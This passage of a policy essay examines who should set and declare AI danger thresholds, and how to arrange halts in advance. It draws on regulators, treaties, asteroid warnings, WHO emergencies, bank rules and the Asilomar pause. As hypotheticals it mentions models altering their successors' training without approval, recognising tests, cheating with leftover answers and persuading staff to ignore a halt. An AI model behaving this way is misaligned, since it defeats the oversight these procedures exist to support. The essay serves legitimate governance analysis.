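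A panel would also need rules about who sits on it and how it votes. If three of its ten members came from AI companies and every decision had to be unanimous, each company would have a veto. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence thresholds was among those the experts agreed with most (1.54). Companies could give evidence to the panel without having a vote.

### Why not leave it to the companies?

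AI companies' staff usually have the first chance to see dangerous behaviour, and they can stop a training run the same day. When MPs questioned AI companies in October 2026, OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model's alignment had not progressed enough, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. No regulator had ordered OpenAI to do so. Anthropic's Lord Booth-Smith told the MPs that his company thought its deployed models were safe, but this did not cover any models it used only internally.

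Even an honest company has different incentives from the public. Suppose releasing a model would earn $10 billion but carry a 0.1% chance of a disaster costing the world $100 trillion. The expected cost to the world is $100 billion, ten times the gain. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $1 billion and the release looks profitable. If the disaster were extinction, the company's leaders would die too, which gives them a strong reason to be careful, but they would still be accepting the risk for 8 billion people who had no say.

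In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting Dario Amodei lead a slowdown. Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Karpf also thinks that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them if they got in its way.

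Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because banks admit supervisors only when governments require it. He notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators earning a fifth of that for similar work would eventually apply to join the company, and that if the company's funders matched its salaries, the evaluators would depend on those funders. He expects something like the relationship between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its misleading accounts.

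Two months later, Amodei asked for laws on embedded evaluators and waiting periods. Anthropic could not revise such laws by itself, which answers part of Karpf's objection. But Anthropic already had a shorter waiting period of its own, so Karpf's complaint that Amodei wants governments to impose practices Anthropic has already adopted remains unanswered. A rule that suits Anthropic can still make everyone safer, but lawmakers should ask critics and competitors what it leaves out.

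Karpf's argument is strongest on the power to change the rules. Anthropic rewrote its own policy in February 2026, and no outside body could have stopped it. He says less about how a government would get enough information to do better. The solution is to require companies to hand over evidence and to let them declare a threshold crossed at any time, but to leave the final decision that it has not been crossed to someone else.

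### Governments and parliaments

In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants government, rather than companies, to decide which risks from AI society should accept. Its 11 members, who come from three parties, conclude in *Guardrails for growth: AI safety and security* (18 November 2026) that these decisions "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", with advice from researchers. They point out that voluntary cooperation with AISI doesn't guarantee early access to models, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

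The House of Commons select committee wants ministers to decide which risks are acceptable, AISI to supply technical evidence, and a new regulator to enforce the rules, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, prohibit a release or suspend a service. A significant change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. The committee wants the government to introduce a bill in the next session of Parliament.

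This plan avoids a weakness of company frameworks, since the body that sets the limit would not profit from exceeding it. It also separates testing from enforcement, so companies might talk more openly to AISI than to an enforcer. The separation would work only if AISI had to pass serious findings to the regulator. Parliament would also have to specify which of the three bodies can declare a threshold crossed, or each could wait for another to do it.

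*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found in September that many British regulators deal with some harms from AI, but none coordinates the work. It recommends a single independent body with its own legal powers. This body would set codes of practice, monitor risks and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. A single body would prevent regulators from passing responsibility to one another. But if it missed a danger or came under the industry's influence, the failure could affect the rules, the monitoring and the penalties at once.

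The government had not committed to either plan by the autumn. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to the Commons committee on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Companies, however, can't prepare for a limit until someone chooses it.

Another weakness of national governments is that each answers mainly to its own voters. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so a US government that counted only American lives would count about one in 25 deaths from a global catastrophe, while American companies would receive much of the profit from AI. Election gives a government authority to accept risks for its own people, but hardly for anyone else. Britain, by contrast, has no jurisdiction over most of the companies that could endanger its people, because they are in the United States and China.

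### What authorities can already do

The legal powers of public authorities differ greatly, especially over a company that refuses to stop:

| Rules | Information authorities receive | Penalties | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents and technical documents; the European Commission can also test models | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market |
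| California's SB 53 | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | Up to $1 million per violation | No general power |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Serious incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | No general power |
| White House Accord | Whatever companies choose to share | None | None |
| Britain, before any new law | What companies share voluntarily with AISI | None specific to frontier AI | No power to prevent a release |

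The European rules come closest to dividing the five jobs. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the Commission's AI Office to a model that may pose a systemic risk, and the Commission then decides what to do. But companies that follow the EU's code of practice still decide for themselves how much risk to accept. The EU's AI Act also applies most strongly to models offered in Europe. It would be much harder to use against a model that a company keeps in California for its own research, and recursive self-improvement may start with such a model.

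California leaves companies almost entirely free to choose the thresholds that the state then enforces. New York requires faster incident reports than California usually does, but neither state has a general power to halt a dangerous model. A fine of $1 million is small for a company that expects billions from a release, though the lawsuit and publicity may hurt it more.

Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Nobody can enforce these promises in court. The accord could still help if it makes boards ask harder questions, but it gives no public official the right to see a model, declare a threshold crossed or order a stop.

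The US government does have other powers. In June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its most capable models, which was faster than any new law could have been. But without a threshold set in advance, an official using general powers has to decide how much risk is tolerable at the same time as ordering the response. Companies can't know beforehand what would trigger an order, and the public can't tell whether another company would be treated the same way.

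### Technical institutes and licensed auditors

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025, would give much more authority to technical experts. Countries that signed would set a compute threshold, and developers that exceeded it would face audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

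The treaty is conditional because it requires a pause only if the institutes find such a risk. Governments that disagree about the danger could therefore all sign it. The institutes could also act faster than diplomats, because governments would have agreed to the pause beforehand. But the same institutes would measure the risk, declare it too high and order the pause. Unless the treaty set an acceptable level of risk, they would make that political choice as well.

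An institute with technical knowledge but no such authority can evidently get an elected leader's attention within a day. AISI's letter of 29 November warned Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control it. He read parts of the letter to MPs the next day, according to *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), and the government published it that afternoon. However, no company had to change anything as a result.

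Other countries' institutes may be much weaker. The American one, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, around one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. That would pay for 25 people at $400,000 each and leave nothing for computing. Under the treaty, this institute would have to assess most of the world's leading AI companies.

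Licensed auditors could provide more staff. A government could license them, pay them from a levy on all frontier companies and choose which auditor inspects which company. An auditor's pay would then not depend on pleasing the company it inspects. This would address most of the concern behind Karpf's comparison with Arthur Andersen, though auditors might still hope for a job at the company later. The licensing rules would also have to allow new methods, since a fixed list of approved tests could soon be out of date.

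Auditors are well placed to measure, but they have no mandate to choose how much risk the public should bear. They could share the job of declaring a crossing with others. Suppose an institute, an auditor and an international panel all watch the same threshold. After a real crossing, each has a 20% chance of staying silent because it lacks access or comes under pressure. Each also has a 5% chance of declaring a crossing that has not happened. If their errors are independent, the result depends heavily on how many have to agree:

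| Rule | Real crossing goes undeclared | False declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three can declare | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Two must agree | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 48.8% | 0.01% |

If all three bodies had to agree, they would miss almost half of the real crossings. As with test alarms, it is better to let any one body declare a crossing, provided that the first step is easy to reverse. Even under this rule, the bodies could miss many more crossings than the table suggests if they had the same funders or relied on the same data from the company.

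### International bodies

Burnham wants countries to agree on limits through the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. On 30 November 2026, he proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, as the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
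- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham told MPs that the independent experts could work inside the AI companies. He also offered AISI's help to other countries. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

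The guardrails are principles that governments would still have to turn into thresholds. "Step in" might mean that a company can switch off its own model, or that a government can halt training across the whole industry. Two countries could sign the same compact while expecting very different actions. Common tests and definitions would reduce that risk, so AISI's standards may matter more than the compact's wording.

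The G20's main advantage is that it includes both the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. But it works by consensus and cannot compel its members. WSOC-TV contrasts Burnham's warning with Trump's position that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Trump's government could sign a compact too weak to restrain American companies, or refuse to sign one.

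Britain wants the leaders to sign the compact at a summit in November 2027, a year after Burnham proposed it. Burnham said that waiting until then to respond would be too late, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. The Commons committee also warned that seeking an international agreement must not delay domestic safeguards, the Society for Computers & Law reports. Countries can pass their own laws first and align their thresholds later, as long as those laws let them change the thresholds.

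The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, has a wider membership but a narrower job. Its 40 members serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their countries. They assess existing research and write an annual report that has to be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do.

The panel could help countries agree on what the evidence shows, including countries that have no frontier AI companies but would bear much of the risk. It could also suggest how to define a threshold. It is badly suited to declaring that one has been crossed, because it has no right to examine unreleased models and a yearly report would often come too late. If governments wanted it to do more, they could let it publish urgent warnings and give it access to findings from institutes like AISI.

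### The public

Citizens have the best claim to decide how much risk they will bear, but most have never studied AI. Schuett and colleagues found only modest support for seeking the general public's input on thresholds (0.66), and more for consulting the people most affected by the risks (1.04). Extinction would affect everyone equally, so in that case the two groups are the same. Some participants worried that people without technical knowledge could contribute little.

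That worry applies to writing a threshold or judging a test, but much less to choosing a tolerable risk. People can consider whether faster cures would justify a 1% chance of extinction without understanding how a model works. Experts could explain the evidence and their disagreements, and citizens could then decide how much risk the benefits justify.

Open consultations represent the public poorly because the people who respond are likely to have unusually strong opinions or a professional interest. Schuett and colleagues held one alongside their survey, and 45 people took part. A citizens' panel chosen at random would represent the population better. Ireland used one in 2016 and 2017, when 99 citizens heard evidence about the country's ban on abortion and recommended changing it. Voters approved the change in a referendum in 2018.

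A panel on AI could state the highest risk it would accept for various benefits, and parliament could adopt its answer or explain why not. Its members would need to hear from both optimists and pessimists, because whoever picks the experts could influence the panel's answer. Governments need the public's answer before a threshold is crossed, so the panel would not have to respond to an emergency, which it could not do.

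### Capture, expertise and the abuse of state power

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of this in AI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The committee thought fears of extinction were exaggerated and wanted more competition, but it also called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. Even people who doubt that AI is an existential threat can worry that a few companies could end up writing their own rules.

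A recent British case shows how close public bodies and AI companies can be. Matt Clifford chairs the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which invests public money in research, much of it related to AI, and used to advise the prime minister on AI. In 2026, he accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to keep the public post. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information and whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by keeping Clifford out of particular decisions.

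A ban on moving straight from a regulator to an AI company would reduce this danger, but it would also shrink the pool of experts willing to join the regulator. Paying people during a waiting period after they leave would cost little compared with the sums at stake. A regulator could also borrow academics for short investigations and let outside researchers test its conclusions.

Governments would need less expertise to regulate frontier AI if the burden of proof fell on AI companies. Officials would struggle to judge a new training method without help, but aviation regulators can refuse to approve an aircraft they couldn't have designed, because the manufacturer has to supply the evidence. An AI regulator would still need staff who can tell when a safety case leaves out something important.

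The hardest objection to answer is that a government could abuse its power to stop dangerous AI. It could halt the models of a company whose leaders criticise it and approve those of a friendly one, or declare an emergency to take over a company's best model. A safeguard against loss of control would then have concentrated power, which is another route to existential catastrophe.

Dividing the jobs would also prevent ministers from inventing a danger by themselves, because an independent body would have to declare a crossing before they could order a stop. Courts could review the order quickly while the stop remains in force, and the order could expire unless parliament renews it. The law could let the government halt a model but not use it, sell it or take its weights. A wrongful halt would then cost a company money and delay useful products, but it would not give the people who ordered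 it control of a powerful AI system.

These limits would do little against a government that builds dangerous AI itself. The EU AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the UN's scientific panel deals only with non-military AI. An army could therefore cross a threshold at which a company would have to stop. Secrecy would make outside inspection harder, but a parliamentary committee and independent evaluators with security clearance could apply the same threshold to the government's systems.

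## Arranging the response in advance

Declaring that an AI system has crossed a threshold only helps if someone acts on it. Governments have mostly not decided what they would do, for how long, or how it would end. They could decide this in advance by setting trigger points, which are thresholds tied to particular actions.

People can agree on a rule more easily before they know whom it will hurt. Nobody yet knows which company will first build a model that can develop its own successor, so each company has some reason to accept a rule that would stop the first one to do so. Agreeing early also leaves time to prepare. If a government needs a year to pass a law, hire inspectors and build a secure testing site, a capability that doubles every four months will grow eightfold in that time.

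But people may specify the wrong danger. OpenAI's written thresholds, for example, covered its models' abilities but not their unauthorised actions. They may also abandon a commitment when it becomes expensive, and Anthropic has already dropped its pledge to pause. Four older arrangements show how people have dealt with these problems elsewhere.

### Asteroid warnings

Observatories and space institutions cooperate through the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), and space agencies through the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG). IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report* (2017) sets out three trigger points:

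| Action | Chance of impact | Size of object | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN warns governments | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
| Countries start preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Under 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Under 50 years |

The report explains each choice. The 1% limit, for example, is a compromise between alarming people too often and warning them too late. Karnofsky notes that AI companies published their first tripwires without explaining how they chose them. This makes it harder to judge whether a later change is an improvement.

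The rules had their first real test in January 2025. Astronomers had discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 a month earlier, and on 27 January its chance of hitting Earth in 2032 passed 1%. IAWN waited until three centres had calculated the orbit independently and agreed, then notified the United Nations on 29 January, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025). The asteroid was probably between 40 and 90 metres across, so nobody knew whether it exceeded the 50-metre threshold for planning a mission. SMPAG decided it was too early to act.

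IAWN also decided in advance when it would issue another notification. The *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025) lists three conditions: the chance of impact rises above 10%, falls below 1%, or is still above 1% when the asteroid becomes too faint to see in April. The chance peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. Five days later it was 0.004%, and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gave the all-clear on 24 February.

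An asteroid's estimated chance of hitting Earth normally rises before it falls. Suppose an asteroid could pass anywhere along a line 100 times as long as Earth is wide, so that its chance of hitting Earth is about 1%. If new observations shorten the line to 30 Earth-widths and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. If the next observations shorten the line again and Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to almost zero. IAWN's *Potential Impact Notification 2024 YR4* had warned that the chance might reach a couple of tens of percent but would more likely fall below 1%, so governments had no reason to see the rise as a failure of the system.

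The case also revealed gaps. IAWN (2025) recorded that some members struggled to decide what to publish, and that astronomers must check old images carefully before adding them to the data. The trigger points also cover only Earth, and the asteroid still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon, though ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reports that new telescope observations have since ruled this out. According to IAWN's *22nd Meeting of the Steering Committee*, the committee decided that impacts elsewhere need no formal alert, though it might go further if people were in danger.

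The system passed an easy test, because it only had to send a warning. Nobody had to pay for a space mission or evacuate a city. An asteroid also follows known laws of motion and has no owner who profits from it.

### Health emergencies

Under the International Health Regulations, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a public health emergency of international concern. This requires an extraordinary event that could spread disease between countries and may need a coordinated response, so deciding whether an event qualifies takes judgement. Countries have 48 hours to assess a suspicious event and another 24 to notify WHO if it may qualify. After a declaration, WHO issues temporary recommendations, which are not binding and expire after three months unless WHO extends them.

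WHO has sometimes been slow. It declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa in August 2014, more than four months after the outbreak became public and after more than 900 people had died. It acted much sooner in May 2026, when Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Congo's Ituri province had eight confirmed cases and 246 suspected ones. dpa-AFX's *Ebola Outbreak In Central Africa Declared International Emergency* reports that the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the emergency before convening his expert advisory committee.

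Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026) adds that WHO asked both countries to strengthen testing and advised others not to close their borders. Closures could push travellers towards informal crossings, where officials would find them harder to monitor. They can also punish a country for reporting an outbreak honestly. WHO (2026) updated its recommendations in November after its expert committee met, so the danger continued after the declaration and required a long response.

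An early declaration doesn't guarantee early action. WHO declared an emergency over Covid-19 on 30 January 2020, with fewer than 100 known cases outside China, but many governments did little until March. The declaration was the highest alarm then available under international law, according to WHO's *Six Years After Covid-19's Global Alarm*. Amended regulations that came into force in September 2025 added a higher level, the pandemic emergency. The new level could make governments pay more attention, but it would not force them to act.

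### Failing banks

US banking law does force someone to act. In the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover. Their losses grew, and taxpayers paid more than $120 billion. In 1991, Congress therefore required regulators to take particular steps, called prompt corrective action, as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what would be left for the owners if the bank sold everything and paid its debts. Regulators use several measures of it, and the simplest compares capital with the bank's assets:

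| Capital as a share of assets | What must happen |
|---|---|
| Below 4% | The bank submits a recovery plan, normally within 45 days, and faces limits on growth and dividends |
| Below 3% | The regulator takes stronger steps, such as making the bank raise money or replace its managers |
| 2% or less | The regulator puts the bank under outside control within 90 days, unless it documents why another action would work better |

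Suppose a bank has $10 billion of assets and $500 million of capital, or 5%. If it loses $150 million, its capital falls to about 3.6% of its assets and it has to submit a plan. If it loses another $160 million, its capital falls just below 2% and the 90 days begin. The bank still has $190 million of capital, so the rule is meant to close it before depositors or the public have to cover its losses.

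These rules made it harder for regulators to wait and hope, but they did not prevent large losses. Hundreds of banks failed after the 2008 financial crisis, costing the deposit insurance fund tens of billions of dollars. A bank's capital figures often fell only after it had made its bad loans.

A rule that measures the wrong thing can fail to trigger intervention, as happened with Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had lost billions on bonds it had not yet sold, but most of those losses did not count in its official capital. By that measure, it had more than enough capital, so the rule never required anyone to act. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, and the state closed the bank the next morning.

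### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into bacteria related to those in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to defer two types of experiment until they understood the dangers better.

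Scientists paused this work without a numerical trigger or a law to enforce the pause. They acted on a plausible danger before it had harmed anyone, and they planned an international meeting to decide what to do next. About 150 people attended the meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They let most of the work resume under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk, and they continued to defer the most dangerous experiments. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory.

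Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium in its seven months. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as evidence accumulated. In one experiment, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria, which proved far less infectious than the virus. This was direct evidence about the accident people had feared.

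The pause was easier to keep than one on AI would be, because most of the laboratories depended on public grants and there was almost no industry yet. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme to develop such weapons with genetic engineering, so the good record of the open laboratories is weak evidence of what a hostile state would do.

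### What carries over to AI

| Precedent | Trigger | Decider | Automatic consequence | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid warnings | Over 1% chance of impact, object over 10 metres | IAWN, after orbit centres agree | A notice to governments | Notice in two days, all-clear in four weeks; costly steps untested |
| WHO emergencies | An extraordinary event that could spread between countries | WHO's director-general, advised by experts | Temporary recommendations that nobody has to follow | Late for Ebola in 2014; early for Covid-19, but many governments waited |
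| US bank rules | Capital below set shares of assets | The bank's regulator | Limits on growth, then outside control | Less room for delay, but large losses and a missed failure in 2023 |
| DNA moratorium | A plausible danger, with no fixed limit | Leading scientists | None | No known breach in seven months; did not cover weapons |

AI rules could begin with an inexpensive step, require independent confirmation and announce the conditions for an all-clear, as the asteroid network does. They could also adopt WHO's short reporting deadlines and use recommendations that expire, as WHO's do. The most important feature to copy is the legal duty in the bank rules, which makes it harder for a regulator to do nothing. The DNA moratorium is a reason to give any pause a deadline for deciding what will replace it.

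Measurements are a less reliable guide to danger in AI than in astronomy or banking. Astronomers can predict an orbit years ahead and reduce their uncertainty by looking again, but repeated tests of an AI model may become less reliable because the model can learn to recognise them. A bank's capital is easier to measure than a model's ability to build its successor, and even that measure failed in 2023. Deposit insurance can repay customers after a mistake, but nothing could undo an existential catastrophe. AI rules therefore need earlier triggers than banking rules, and officials need permission to act on dangers that the triggers miss.

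### Preparing for a loss of control

Governments have not finished basic planning for an AI emergency. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, lists about 400 open questions. One is what a suitable emergency plan for governments and AI developers would be, including how they would limit the immediate harm and learn the right lessons from it.

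*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed answer, for a scenario in which the US government has taken over the development of AI that can match people at all mental work. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by calling a designated contact, who would carry out the halt without needing anyone else's approval. The contact would not talk to the model while on duty, so that it could not persuade them to ignore the call. The staff would have to justify the halt within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

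Continuing the project would be much harder than stopping it. Before training a model, using it internally or giving it new permissions, the developers would have to present a safety case to a board of technical experts, which could approve it only by a supermajority. The US president could also order a halt, but would have to go through the same contact because the data centres would have no outside connection.

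An employee with the power to halt a run might abuse it to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse considers letting staff request a pause instead, but a very fast emergency might leave no time for review. Occasional mistakes would waste little time if someone senior had to approve any halt longer than an hour. If 2,000 employees each had a one-in-1,000 chance of wrongly halting a run in a given year, the project would lose about two hours a year.

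Warnings also have to reach people who can act. The US government set up a message system called CRITIC for urgent intelligence. In its first year, the time such information took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still runs drills in which staff try to deliver a message within ten minutes. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a similar system for reporting dangerous AI capabilities. A drill based on the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI was slow to trace to its own agents, would be a good start.

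The asteroid agencies already practise like this. When 2024 YR4 appeared, SMPAG had been meeting every week since August for an exercise about an imaginary asteroid. Governments could rehearse an AI emergency too, and would probably discover missing phone numbers and unclear legal powers when these gaps would do little harm.

Under the plan for a national project, there would be no domestic competitor to overtake the project during a halt. Private companies lack that advantage, but they could still adopt the rule that one person can stop a run and a large majority must agree to restart it.

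### The main design choices

#### Fixed rules or judgement

A fixed rule is hard to dispute and lets companies know what to expect, but officials who can use their judgement can respond to dangers the rule doesn't cover. Governments can combine the two by making the fixed trigger the latest point at which officials must act, while letting them act earlier if they publish their reasons. For example, if bank regulators had only had a fixed capital rule to enforce, they would have had no grounds to question Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses before the bank failed.

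The rule should require only a short, reversible stop. If it required a ten-year pause, a single faulty test could trigger one, and leaders would be more likely to ignore the rule. Longer stops should require more human judgement and political approval.

#### Who must prove what

Behrens and Özcan found that in the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries, governments usually decide what level of risk is acceptable, and companies have to show that they meet it. The burden doesn't have to be the same for every company. In most countries, ordinary food businesses only have to register, while riskier ones, such as companies that process animal products, need a licence.

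AI law could make a similar distinction. Developers of ordinary models could go ahead unless a regulator had evidence of danger. Once a model set off an early alarm, its developer would have to show that it was safe. This would spare most developers the cost of a full safety case and put the burden of proof on the company with the best access to the evidence.

The strongest objection is that nobody may be able to prove that a very advanced model is safe, so a temporary stop could become a permanent ban. Hastings-Woodhouse partly accepts this and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A government that requires such proof should say openly that the stop may last for years. It should also write down the standard before any company needs to meet it, or officials could keep adding requirements.

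#### When experts disagree

In July 2022, nine members of WHO's expert committee opposed declaring an emergency over mpox, a viral disease, and six supported it. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one anyway. The rules already gave him the authority to decide, so the committee's split did not prevent a decision.

For AI, a split among experts could count as a failure to rule out the danger, which would be enough for a temporary stop. Restarting should require a supermajority of experts but not unanimity, because a unanimity rule would let one stubborn expert block a safe system forever. Experts in the minority should publish their reasons so others can later check who was right.

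#### When an emergency order ends

An expiry date makes it harder for a government to keep emergency powers indefinitely. But if parliament can't agree on an extension, a dangerous training run could restart when the order expires. To prevent this, the law could keep the suspect model on hold until it passes a safety review, while letting restrictions on the rest of the company's work end automatically. A court could examine the hold every 90 days.

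#### What permits a restart

The passage of time is not evidence of safety. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes that a worldwide halt last until there is "justified confidence" that work can resume without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. For a stop on a single model, the evidence needed depends on what the investigators find:

- If the alarm was false, they have to explain what caused it and show that the model lacks the dangerous ability.
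- If the ability is real, the company has to show that its safeguards would contain it. People who did not design those safeguards should test them, using attacks that the company has not seen.
- If nobody can explain the alarm, the hold continues.

The restart should happen in stages. Biologists resumed their work after Asilomar with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and an AI company could likewise resume with less computing power and closer monitoring.

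### An illustration

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a country wants to stop any AI that can build a more capable successor without human help. Its law sets an early-warning test of 40 research jobs from the company's last model-building project. A model triggers the warning if it completes 20 of them alone, or if anyone sees it change its successor's training without approval.

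| Step | Who decides | Time limit | If they miss the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early sign | Any technical employee or embedded evaluator | Immediate halt; report to the regulator within 24 hours | The company faces a fine |
| First hold | The regulator's duty officer | 3 days from the early sign to confirm or lift the halt | The halt continues |
| Confirmation | A state testing institute and an evaluator chosen by the regulator, working separately | 14 days | The ability counts as not ruled out |
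| Declaration | The head of the institute, who must declare a crossing unless both teams rule it out | 1 day | The threshold counts as crossed |
| Temporary stop | The regulator | 1 day to issue an order lasting 90 days, renewable once | The order takes effect automatically |
| Appeal | A special court with technical advisers | 14 days; the stop remains in force | The order shrinks to cover only the model |
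| Restart | A licensing board of nine experts, with at least six votes | 30 days after the company submits a safety case | The model stays on hold, and the board explains the delay to parliament |

Suppose an engineer sees that a model in training has completed 23 of the 40 jobs and halts the run. The duty officer confirms the halt on day 3. The institute then finds that the model can build an improved version of a small AI system in a sealed data centre. The other evaluator can't reproduce this result but can't rule out that the model has the ability. The head of the institute declares a crossing on day 18, and the order follows on day 19.

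The order bars the company from training successors to the model or using it for AI research. Customers keep the products they already have. The government may inspect the model but not use it or take its weights. The company appeals on day 25, arguing that its staff approve every important change. By day 39, the court has upheld the stop but allowed the company to test repairs under the evaluators' supervision.

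On day 70, the company submits a safety case. On day 100, the board votes six to three to let it resume for 30 days with a tenth of the planned computing power. If the monitors find nothing wrong, the board votes on the next stage. If they find a problem, the engineer still has the power to halt the run.

#### If the alarm is false

Now suppose the evaluator discovers on day 8 that the model found the answers in old code left on the server. Without them, it completes only 11 jobs. The institute agrees on day 10, and the halt ends without a declaration, though the model's cheating still needs investigation.

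If the run used 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, the idle chips would cost $4.8 million a day, or $48 million for the ten days. The company could reduce this cost by using the chips to serve customers. If both teams had failed to spot the mistake, the stop could have lasted until day 109 and cost about $520 million in idle chips, plus whatever the delay cost the business.

Companies might hide early signs to avoid such losses. The government could repay part of the computing cost when a company reports promptly and the alarm proves false, and impose heavy fines for late reports. The government should also fix the faulty test immediately. Removing old answers from a server doesn't loosen the threshold, so it wouldn't need the one-year wait suggested earlier for changes that do.

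The procedure works well if false alarms are occasional but badly if they are frequent. With six ten-day halts a year, the company would lose two months of training, and its staff might start to ignore the alarms. The regulator would then need a better test, even if the existing one never missed a dangerous model.

#### If a rival state refuses to stop

Suppose instead that the alarm is real, and a rival state's best model is seven months behind. On day 19, the government tells the rival what it has found, without revealing how to reproduce it. It offers to let inspectors verify that it has stopped if the rival stops too, but the rival refuses.

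If the rival keeps up its pace and the company makes no progress, the lead shrinks to about three and a half months by day 109, when the first order ends. If the order is renewed, the lead falls to about two weeks by day 199. The procedure gives the government roughly half a year to find a solution or negotiate. It can't make the rival stop, and a longer halt would need parliament's approval.

Governments can make agreement on AI risks more likely by preparing for talks in advance. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy group AI Safety Connect, argues that the United States and China should set up channels for discussing loss of control and recursive self-improvement before they need them. He points to the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which set no limits on harmful chemicals but gave countries common definitions and a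 place to compare data. Two years later, after researchers had reported the ozone hole, governments agreed on binding limits. Countries could similarly agree now on what counts as a dangerous AI system and how to verify a halt. Verification would be harder for AI, though, because a state can hide a model, whereas countries could measure the ozone hole without one another's permission.

The rival's refusal should not end the stop automatically. A model that its developers can't control is dangerous to their own country, whether or not a rival is close behind. Ending the stop automatically would also repeat the weakness of Anthropic's current policy, under which one careless competitor can cancel a commitment to delay. Supporters of a restart could reply that the rival might use its own AI to dominate everyone else. Which danger is greater depends on the evidence about both systems, so it can't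 be decided by a rule written years earlier.

Parliament should get that evidence from people who don't work for the company, because the company gains if lawmakers overestimate the rival. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour when the United States was ahead. The licensing board should judge only whether the model is safe, and should not lower its standard because of the rival. Parliament could still vote to restart a model that had failed the safety review, but its members would have to accept that risk publicly and by name.
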